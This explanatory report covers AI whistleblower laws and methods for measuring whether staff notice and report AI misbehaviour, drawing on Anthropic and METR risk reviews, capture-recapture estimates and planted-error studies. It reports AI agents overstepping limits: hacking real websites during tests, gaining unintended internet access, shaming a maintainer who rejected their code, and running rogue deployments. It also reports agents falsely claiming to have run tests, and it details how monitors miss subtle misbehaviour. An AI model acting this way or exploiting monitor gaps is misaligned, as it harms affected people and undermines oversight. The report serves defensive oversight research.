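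| The company didn't tell the state about that incident within 15 days of discovering it | Yes, because the company violated the act |

The last row shows that the company's response can matter more than what the model did. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that the company skipped a promised check has a clearer claim than one who reports only that the model lied.

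Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. This addresses both the fear of exposure and the fear that nothing will happen. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion may therefore have the right to report it but no protection under this section if the company identifies them. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nonetheless counts the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights among the law's strengths.

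If a covered employee sues and proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which lets them report violations of SB 53 but doesn't give them the same protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The new provisions don't protect staff at a bank or a hospital who use someone else's model.

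Congress has not yet filled these gaps. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, was still a bill in August 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the industry, whatever their job. It would cover reports of violations of federal law and of substantial, specific dangers to public safety, health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to involve lawbreaking, as the legal research organisation LawAI points out, so the bill would reach more cases of model misbehaviour than SB 53 does.

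However, a company must also have failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want to remove this condition, because an employer could cite even a superficial response as a defence. They also warn that the bill leaves out people at independent organisations who test a company's models without a paid contract. The bill also offers no financial rewards, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

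Three broader AI bills were also before Congress in early December 2026. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so California's protections would survive if any passed. Richter and Kusner note that the European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act.

From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Like any count of reports, it won't distinguish how often people notice problems from how willing they are to report them. Researchers also can't treat covered employees and their colleagues as randomly assigned to reporting channels, because the people whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour are the most likely to see it.

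## What staff reports reveal about model misbehavior

AI companies sometimes count their own employees as a safeguard. The argument is that if a model did something dangerous while staff were using it, somebody would notice and report it, so a lack of reports suggests that the model is behaving safely. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of dangerous actions staff would notice and what share of those they would report.

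### Employees as a safeguard

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied partly on this argument in a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). It rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. Anthropic wrote that employees "routinely report" surprising or concerning behaviour, using the thumbs-down button in the chat app or internal Slack channels, and that they are especially inclined to do so in their first few days with a new model. It expected ordinary use to be one of the main ways staff would detect and report sabotage attempts.

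That expectation combines a claim about noticing with a claim about reporting. "Routinely report" describes how many reports arrive, not what share of noticed cases they cover. If staff notice 1,000 oddities a week and report 50, they report routinely, but the reporting rate r is only 5%. On noticing, Anthropic wrote that staff use a new model more cautiously at first.

Other details in the same document suggest that staff would miss a lot of misbehavior. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users to approve unusual commands, but this check was weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Most users had the agent's code changes approved automatically and only sometimes skimmed or read the code.

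Anthropic also used an automated monitor, itself a Claude model. For more than 90% of employees, it checked a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands, and a researcher reviewed the most suspicious ones, roughly ten a week. Anthropic reported that automated monitors had caught some but not all of the cases in which Claude clearly did something the user hadn't intended. All the known cases were harmless. Anthropic must have learned of the missed cases in another way, perhaps from the staff concerned. It didn't say how many cases came from each source. With those counts, readers could have estimated how many cases nobody found.

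### What "no reports received" shows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished material from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low, but wrote that arguments from "not finding any concerning incidents" would be more convincing if Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and shared them with reviewers.

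Documenting minor incidents shows whether the reporting system works. If a company has a file of 40 harmless incidents that records who reported each one and how quickly, an outsider can see that staff speak up, which would be impossible to tell from an empty file.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (its published safety rules) related to sabotage risks. This answer covers only the company's conduct. An engineer who had caught Claude lying about a test, for example, would have had no breach of policy to report.

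Even for breaches of policy, how much an outsider can learn from the answer depends on how many people would have known about a breach. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance of a serious breach at 10%, and each person who knew of one would decide independently whether to report it.

| People who would know | Chance that each reports | Chance of no reports if there was a breach | Chance of a breach, given no reports |
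|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 77% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 3% | 0.3% |

For the outsider, silence is very weak evidence in the first row and strong evidence in the other two. The evidence in those two rows is weaker if colleagues rely on one another to speak up. METR had neither of the figures it needed to choose between the rows.

Interviews could have supplied some of this information. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its model, then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR wrote its review, it had completed one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies.

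One interview can rule out very little. If 90% of the informed staff had disagreed with the company's answers, a single interviewee would still have had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing. If twenty interviews had turned up no disagreement, we could have been 95% confident that less than about 14% of the informed staff disagreed. Both figures assume that interviewees are chosen at random, but an open call may attract those with the least to complain about.

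METR learned more by asking Anthropic for details. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its intentions. After METR's request, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was not necessarily dishonest, since perhaps nobody had looked closely enough.

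### The 2026 risk reports

In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was more cautious about relying on staff. It said it had put "only modest effort" into evaluating how reliable human reports are, and was not confident that staff would report every important category of problem. The paragraph on employees repeats most of the pilot's wording but leaves out the greater caution with new models and the expectation that ordinary use would be a main way of catching sabotage. These cuts may mean little, because elsewhere Anthropic still expected informal monitoring by users to be especially effective against targeted sabotage of safety research.

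Anthropic also suggested that users are poor at checking the agent's commands because they see almost no malicious ones and stop being careful. A well-behaved model can therefore make its users worse at noticing when it misbehaves.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low, but noted mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's pre-release assessment had missed and thought that more might remain undetected. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This argument from silence works well for dramatic harm, which people are unlikely to miss or keep quiet about, but not for subtle misbehaviour. Anthropic did not monitor outside use for sabotage and relied on users to volunteer what they saw.

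METR's sharpest criticism was of a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Initially, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then counted them all as saying no and reported that none of the 16 thought so. The survey was about ability, but a survey about misbehaviour could go wrong in the same ways.

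According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. Staff read at the start of the survey that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table had questions about capabilities "we don't expect to see". One of the five employees never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

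The choice of whom to contact may matter most. If a company questions only the people who gave worrying answers, the follow-up can only reduce the number of worrying answers. Five people apparently misread the question or changed their minds, and some of the other 11 might have done so too. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic applied strong pressure. But an employee who says "yes, the agent misled me" and then gets a message from the safety team asking what they meant may well decide it wasn't so serious. A company that wants to clarify answers should contact a random sample of everyone who responded.

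The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low. One reason was that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) cited these break-ins when questioning whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. By his account, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review started after events at OpenAI.

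In this case, a search of old records found three incidents that staff had apparently not reported. Nobody may have read those records at the time, so the lack of reports doesn't show that staff kept quiet or failed to recognise what they saw. If three of the 141,006 runs contained a break-in, an employee who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. Automated tests produce far more material than people can read, so nobody sees most of the misbehaviour in them.

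Some episodes leave no record to search, including one in which agents had access to sensitive resources without the usual restrictions or monitoring. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it therefore couldn't confirm the episode had been harmless. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and was building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

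METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about monitoring. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. Employees can't report a rogue deployment they don't know about, so an absence of staff reports is almost no evidence that none has happened.

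Outside evaluators, like employees, don't report everything they notice, and METR was open about its own reasons. Companies could withdraw from the exercise without anyone announcing it, and could have their unpublished information redacted. METR also depends on good working relationships with them, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

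### Incidents that users post online

Members of the public use many of the same models and usually risk little by complaining about them. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected 3.4 million posts from X. Each post mentioned AI together with words that suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a chat. One LLM discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Another scored these out of 9 for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or of related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction.

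The model scored 895 posts at 5 or higher, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents from five months. Most were borderline, since 516 scored exactly 5, which allowed for partial evidence or minor misbehaviour. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

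On 52 test posts, the scoring model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 0.77 is probably a little high, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the model as the best of nine on those same posts.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so a general increase in talk about scheming doesn't explain the rise. But the count could have grown this much without models behaving any worse, if the number of people using agents, the share of them who noticed misbehaviour and the share of those who posted a screenshot had each grown by 70%.

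Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that existing databases, such as the AI Incident Database, systematically under-represent scheming. These databases draw heavily on news stories, and news outlets favour deaths and human drama over incidents such as an agent deleting somebody's files. Entries can also take weeks to appear. The researchers expect that searching other platforms, such as Reddit, would reveal more cases.

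Their own method still depends on someone noticing the misbehaviour and choosing to post it with a picture. Scheming is covert by definition, so the collection includes only cases where the model failed to hide what it was doing or never tried to.

To estimate how many incidents went unposted, researchers need two sources that can each find the same incident independently. Repeat posts don't provide this, because usually only the person at the keyboard saw what happened, and a second post about it is a copy of the first. The 895 posts included at most 197 repeats, so at least 501 of the 698 incidents appeared only once, but that doesn't show that many others went unposted.

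### Estimating how many incidents nobody found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of all the fish.

A company can estimate how many incidents occurred by comparing what an automated monitor finds with what staff report. Suppose that in one month the monitor finds 60 real incidents and staff report 20, including 12 that the monitor also found. The monitor found 12 of the 20 incidents that staff reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, there were about 60/0.6, or 100.

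With small numbers, this simple ratio tends to be too high, so researchers usually use Chapman's version:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents each source found, and m is the number both found. In the example, N is 61 × 21/13 − 1, or about 98. The two sources together found 60 + 20 − 12 = 68 different incidents, so they missed about 30. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 69 to 126.

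The overlap also gives d × r, the chance that an engineer notices an incident and reports it. Staff reported 12 of the monitor's 60 incidents, so the estimate is 20%, with an interval from about 12% to 32%. This assumes one engineer was present at each incident. If three people were present, the 20% is the chance that at least one of them reported it, and the rate per person is lower.

The estimate assumes that all the monitor's flags are real incidents. In early 2026, the first stage of Anthropic's monitoring produced on the order of 10,000 positives a week. Further software filtered these before a researcher read about 20 transcripts. If 20 of the 60 incidents in the example were false alarms, the correct total would be about 65 instead of 98.

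The two sources must also work separately. If the safety team reacts to a flag by asking the engineer what happened, and the engineer then files a report, the overlap grows for a reason unrelated to how easy the incident was to find. If six of the 12 shared incidents arose this way, the company should drop those six staff reports, which leaves 14 reports and an overlap of six, and raises the estimated total to about 130.

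A company that tests its monitor only on artificial incidents, without using staff reports, could overestimate how much real misbehaviour the monitor catches. Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of one set of artificial examples. If the monitor in our example caught 91% of real incidents, the 60 it found would imply a total of about 66, but 68 are already known. This would suggest that real misbehaviour was harder for the monitor to recognise than the test cases. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic check its monitors against incidents that people had identified. That comparison gives a catch rate of 60% in the example.

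### Asking the people who were there

The overlap gives only the product of d and r. To separate them, the company has to find out what the engineers who didn't report had noticed. It could ask an outside interviewer to speak in confidence to the engineers behind all 60 of the monitor's incidents. Suppose that 30 of them noticed the misbehaviour, including the 12 who reported it. Then:

d = 30/60 = 50%

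r = 12/30 = 40%

The intervals are wide, about 38% to 62% for d and 25% to 58% for r, but they are still much more useful than the 20% alone.

As with a suspicion probe, the interviewer should start with an open question about the session and reveal what the monitor found only afterwards. If only engineers with flagged sessions get a call, they can guess from the call that something went wrong, so the company should also interview engineers whose sessions went normally. Their answers also show how often people suspect an agent that did nothing wrong. If 10% of them say the agent misbehaved, some of the 18 silent engineers who claimed to have noticed were probably also mistaken. The correction for false suspicion would reduce the 18 to about 15, which gives a d of about 44% and an r of about 45%.

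Other engineers may deny having noticed, and the results depend heavily on how many do so.

| Share of silent noticers who admit it | Engineers who noticed | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 36 | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 48 | 80% | 25% |

Withholding staff names from the company should raise that share. The interviewer then has to match answers to incidents, keep those matches confidential, and report only totals.

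In a confidential interview, unlike with an indirect question, the interviewer can also ask why somebody said nothing. One likely answer is that they assumed a monitor would catch the problem. If so, a company that installs a monitor may receive fewer staff reports even though its staff notice as much as before, and it should not treat the drop as evidence that its AI agents are behaving better.

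### When both sources catch the same obvious cases

Capture-recapture assumes that incidents which staff report are no easier for the monitor to find than the rest, but they probably are easier. Both the monitor and the engineer will catch an agent that deletes a folder and writes "I shouldn't have done that", while both may miss a small, plausible change to a test.

The company in the following example actually had 200 incidents, of which 40 were obvious and 160 subtle. The monitor catches 70% of the obvious incidents and 20% of the subtle ones, while staff report 40% of the obvious incidents and 2.5% of the subtle ones. The overlaps between what the monitor catches and what staff report are averages, so they aren't whole numbers.

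| Type of incident | Real number | Monitor finds | Staff report | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 28 | 16 | 11.2 |
| Subtle | 160 | 32 | 4 | 0.8 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 20 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same 60, 20 and 12 as before, so the formula again gives 98, less than half the true number. The estimate of d × r is also wrong. Staff reported 20% of the incidents that the monitor found but only 10% of all incidents, because the monitor's finds include too many obvious ones. The follow-up interviews have the same problem, since they cover only incidents that the monitor found. The confidence interval doesn't reflect these errors, because it allows for chance but not for incidents that both sources tend to miss. Even a thousand incidents that neither source could detect would leave all three counts unchanged.

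The opposite error occurs when the sources tend to pick up different kinds of incident. If the monitor looks mainly for security breaches and staff mainly report misleading summaries, the two will rarely find the same incident, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total.

Sorting incidents by type before applying the formula helps with both problems. In the table, the simple ratio gives 28 × 16/11.2 = 40 for the obvious incidents and 32 × 4/0.8 = 160 for the subtle ones, both correct. But the overlap at a real company must be a whole number, and Chapman's formula gives 164 subtle incidents if it is zero and about 82 if it is one. A stable figure would take many months of data, and the models would change in the meantime. Somebody also has to decide which incidents count as subtle without being swayed by who found them.

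A better second source doesn't favour obvious cases. Reviewers could read a random sample of sessions in full, although they would have to read thousands if misbehaviour is rare. For some kinds of misbehaviour, a company can search all its logs. For example, whenever an agent claims to have run a test, a program can check whether the test ran, however convincing the claim sounded. If that search finds 200 false claims and staff reported 20 of them, d × r is 10%, and the company doesn't need to estimate the total. Misbehaviour that leaves no such trace is harder to count, so investigators may have to plant examples to measure how often staff notice it.

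## Designing a study that measures both noticing and reporting

To measure noticing and reporting in one study, researchers have to know who met an AI, see every report, and privately ask everyone what they believed. They also need some groups with no AI, and some with no rule against speaking up. The following design does this for online discussions, and a variant works for staff who use AI models.

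### Setting up the discussions

The study has 800 week-long discussions on a private forum, each with six members. In a random half, the sixth member is an AI with a human name, and in the other half it is another participant. The other five members are the observers, 4,000 in total. The researchers count only suspicions and reports about the sixth member, so an observer who mistakes another observer for a machine doesn't count as having noticed the AI.

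The researchers also randomly assign one of two rules to each discussion. The discouraging rule is "Don't accuse other members of bad faith or of not being who they seem". Moderators remove comments that break it, and a member with two removed comments loses a $5 bonus. The neutral rule is "Keep your comments on the topic". Neither rule mentions AI, because members who read a rule against calling people bots would learn that bots might be present. Both groups have the same button for privately flagging a comment to the moderators.

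This produces four groups of 1,000 observers, and the researchers keep three records for each observer:

- **Public remarks.** The forum holds back any comment that questions who a member is until a moderator has reviewed it. The researchers can then count the attempt without the other observers learning of the suspicion from it.
- **Private flags.** The researchers save the text and time of each one.
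- **A confidential judgment.** At the end of the week, before anyone discloses the AI, all observers fill in a questionnaire that the moderators never see. It starts with open questions about the discussion and ends by asking whether each of the other members was a human or an AI.

Two people who don't know which discussions included an AI judge which remarks and flags count as calling the sixth member an AI. The questionnaire also asks observers whether they thought they were allowed to call somebody a bot in public. If most people in both groups thought so, the discouraging rule wasn't understood, and the study can't measure the effect of such a rule.

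### How many of those who noticed reported it

Suppose the groups with the discouraging rule give these results:

| Discouraging rule | AI present | AI absent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected the sixth member in the questionnaire | 30% | 18% | 12 points (±3.7) |
| Reported the sixth member, publicly or privately | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points (±1.0) |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. For suspicion, the calculation is:

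1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.18 × 0.82/1,000) ≈ 3.7 points

If we treat the excess as the people who noticed, the reporting rate is:

r = 1.5/12 = 12.5%

About one in eight people who noticed the AI reported it, but this figure is much less certain than the 12 points. Dividing the lowest plausible excess of reports by the highest plausible excess of suspicion gives 3%, and dividing the highest by the lowest gives 30%. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once, and Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, gives a narrower range for r of about 5% to 22%.

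Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of reports. Only 20 observers reported an AI and five reported a human, so five more reports of AIs would have raised r from 12.5% to 17%. With four times as many observers and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 8–17%.

These intervals assume that observers are independent, but each discussion has five observers, and all five may notice the same obvious slip by an AI. If the correlation between observers in the same discussion is 0.1, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1, or 1.4. The margin for excess suspicion then grows from 3.7 to 4.4 points, and the researchers would need 1,400 observers in each group to return it to 3.7.

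The estimate also depends on who counts as having noticed. The 12 points leave out everyone who would have suspected a human too. If all of the 30% who suspected the AI had good grounds, r is only 2/30, or one in 15. But some observers may have first suspected an AI when the questionnaire asked about it. Suppose 7% of those who met an AI mentioned suspecting one in the open questions, compared with 1% of the others. The excess is then 6 points, and r is one in four. The researchers should publish all three estimates of r, because they differ by more than a few extra reports would change any one of them.

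### What the neutral rule adds

A reporting rate of one in eight doesn't show that the rule silenced anyone, since the other seven may not have cared. The groups with the neutral rule show how many people report when nothing forbids it:

| Neutral rule | AI present | AI absent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected the sixth member in the questionnaire | 31% | 19% | 12 points (±3.8) |
| Reported the sixth member, publicly or privately | 6.5% | 2% | 4.5 points (±1.8) |

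Here r is 4.5/12, or 37.5%, with an interval from about 24% to 56%. The discouraging rule lowered the excess of reports by 3 points (±2.0), so it seems to have deterred about two-thirds of the people who would otherwise have reported the AI. But even under the neutral rule, more than half of those who noticed the AI didn't report it, perhaps because they were unsure or indifferent, or expected someone else to report it.

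Excess suspicion was the same under both rules, which suggests that the discouraging rule affected what people said and not what they noticed. However, the margin on that comparison is ±5.3 points, so the rule could still have changed noticing by a few points. If excess suspicion had been lower under the discouraging rule, the rule might have made people either less attentive or reluctant to admit a suspicion even in confidence. An indirect question could help separate these explanations, but it would need far more people.

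The researchers should also publish remarks and flags separately. Suppose 50 of the 65 reports of AIs under the neutral rule were public remarks, but only three of the 20 under the discouraging rule were. Someone who read only the threads would conclude that the discouraging rule had cut reporting by 94%, when total reporting had fallen by 69%.

Replacing the discouraging rule with a neutral one also quadrupled the number of observers who mistakenly reported a human as an AI. A forum might therefore reasonably keep the discouraging rule and make its private flags easier to use.

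A rule may have less effect in a week-long study than on a real forum. A participant who breaks it risks losing $5 and the good opinion of five strangers, while a long-standing member of r/changemyview risks being banned from the community.

### Planted cases in other fields

The AI in the sixth seat is a planted case. The investigators put it there, so they know it is an AI. A company can do the same with its staff by planting a model error. Airports, corporate security departments and AI auditors already use planted cases, and each has run into a problem that a study of AI agents would also face.

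At many airports, threat image projection software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the security officer spots it, then reveals that it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening. Because reporting threats is their job, few officers would notice a gun and say nothing, so the hit rate almost entirely measures noticing.

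But it measures noticing of fictional threats, which can look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. The officers judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag. An officer who spots the flaw might still miss a real gun. A company that plants model errors should therefore copy them from real incidents in its logs and check whether engineers outside the study can tell the copies from the originals.

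Companies test their staff with simulated phishing emails, which imitate those that criminals use to steal passwords. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each employee got eight simulated emails and had a button for reporting suspicious messages. The company recorded clicks and reports separately. Employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails and reported 9.4%, so at least about 85% led to neither.

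Those employees may have recognised the email and deleted it, or never opened it. The company didn't record which emails people opened, so the noticing rate could be anywhere from about 9% to well over 90%. Clicking also doesn't prove that someone failed to notice. Of the employees who fell for an email, for example by entering a password, and weren't shown a training page afterwards, 6% reported it immediately.

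Reporting rates also depend on how many people open the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated emails sent to 19,341 employees, who clicked on 12.5% and reported 5.6%. In the campaigns that tracked opening, employees opened 35% of the emails. If that figure holds for the other campaigns, employees reported about 16% of the emails they opened, nearly three times the 5.6% reported among all emails sent. A study of AI agents should likewise count only people who read the agent's messages.

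Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees, who reported 16.8% of the emails and clicked on 7.2%. The difference between 5.6% and 16.8% could be because Walmart's staff are better at recognising phishing or because they are more willing to report it. Nearly 3,000 of them also completed a follow-up survey. Such a survey could separate the two explanations by asking people who had neither clicked nor reported whether they had recognised the email. But fewer than 6% completed this one, and people who answer surveys from the security team are probably also more likely to report things to it.

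### Planting a model error at work

A company can sometimes tell from its logs, without asking, that an engineer noticed a coding agent's error. Suppose investigators have the agent falsely tell 300 engineers, once each, that it ran a set of tests, and truthfully tell another 300 the same thing. The logs show who reported the claim and who ran the tests themselves without reporting it.

| What the engineer did | False claim | True claim | Excess |
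|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the claim | 30 (10%) | 3 (1%) | 9 points |
| Ran the tests again and said nothing | 90 (30%) | 45 (15%) | 15 points |
| Either | 120 (40%) | 48 (16%) | 24 points |

Engineers given false claims were 24 percentage points more likely to rerun the tests or report than engineers given true claims, a comparison that accounts for people who rerun tests anyway. Reports make up 9 of those 24 points, so r, the share of engineers who reported among those who noticed, is about 38%, with an interval from 23% to 55%. The noticing rate could be higher than 24%, since an engineer who noticed but thought the tests didn't matter would not have rerun them or reported.

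The investigators have to keep the planted error harmless, for instance by running the missing tests themselves and blocking the release of any code that fails. They should also record who else saw the error, because a colleague who reviews the code could also notice it.

### Auditors who know what they are looking for

A third kind of planted case is a whole model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's checks on new models would reveal one that was trying to sabotage the company. They trained three models to do things like delete data or break code, but not to hide it, and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results and judge each model.

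The researcher judged all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. The auditing agent alone exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but these got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

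Guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but five models are too few for a precise hit rate or false alarm rate. The exercise also tested only noticing, because the auditor's task was to deliver a verdict and he did not have to decide whether to speak up. He also knew he was looking for saboteurs, and three of the five models were saboteurs. An engineer who uses a coding agent every day may go for months without encountering sabotage and has little reason to look for it.

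### Why people miss rare cases

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that people searching images for a target miss it much more often when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In later experiments, miss rates have risen from about 10% to 30% or 40% just because the target appeared less often.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the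 clinic.

The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%, compared with 27%), although that difference could be due to chance. Putting these rates into the signal detection formulas gives a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. When cancer was rare, the radiologists wanted more evidence before calling a case abnormal. The laboratory session differed in other ways too. For example, no patient's treatment depended on it, but that would probably make people less careful.

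*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Shifts in criterion were larger in smaller studies, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average. The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, perhaps because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were.

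Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, argue that the main cause is lapses of attention rather than a stricter criterion. The confidential questionnaire would not reveal such lapses, because someone whose mind was elsewhere has no doubt to remember, as someone with a strict criterion may.

Rarity probably matters for AI agents too, although these experiments mostly used images. The criterion formula implies that an engineer with a d′ of 2 who wants to be right as often as possible would catch 84% of false claims if half of all claims were false, 32% if one in 20 were, and 10% if one in 100 were. Real people adjust less than this, as the radiologists did, but in the same direction. In a smartphone game about airport security, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared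 less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

A study that plants many errors overstates how often people notice them in ordinary work. Planted errors can also help people detect real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to find rare letters among similar ones, and added extra trials that always contained a target and showed where it was. In one experiment, this raised the share of ordinary targets that people found from 68% to 76%. In another, the extra trials did not help people find a target that never appeared in them. If a company plants only false claims about tests, its engineers may get better at catching those but not at noticing an agent that changes files without permission.

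Spreading the planted errors over more time reduces this problem. Suppose a company's engineers run 30,000 agent sessions a month, and the agent misbehaves in 0.5% of them. Planting 300 errors in one month triples the rate of misbehaviour to 1.5%. Planting them over six months raises it only to about 0.67%. The company can also test the effect by planting errors at two rates in randomly chosen teams. If engineers notice 40% of errors at the higher rate and 25% at the lower one, they probably notice fewer than 25% when nobody is planting any.

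### Consent without a warning

Telling participants that one of them may be an AI would be the most open way to get their consent, but it would make them look for one. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit warning would have changed participants' assumption that their teammates were human. The researchers obtained informed consent beforehand and told everyone about the AIs afterwards.

In the discussion study, the consent form could say that the researchers will withhold some details until the end, without mentioning AI. Participants would know they aren't being told everything and could refuse. Agreeing to this is weaker consent than agreeing to talk to an AI, so the approach suits a debate about film plots better than a support group where people discuss their health.

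The researchers can also measure the effect of a warning by giving one to participants in some extra discussions, chosen at random. Suppose that, with a warning, 45% of participants suspect the sixth member when it is an AI and 30% when it is a human. The excess would rise from 12 to 15 points, and most of the added suspicion would be false.

Participants can give general consent long before they see a planted case. The 14 radiologists in the mammogram study agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising a case as planted during nine months of work. Anyone who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case then learned that it was part of the study. In a company, staff could agree once a year to occasional tests. According to *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), simulated phishing works mainly as a reminder, and employees' alertness fades between tests. A delay between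 consent and the first planted error should therefore bring noticing closer to its usual level, but if the delay is too long, people may forget what they agreed to.

The employees in the phishing study by Lain and colleagues generally knew that their company sent simulated phishing emails, but the company didn't ask for their consent to this study or debrief them. The researchers thought the study's value justified the possible harm, which included wasted time and distrust of the company. One planned email, a fake message from the chief executive, caused so much confusion that the company cancelled it.

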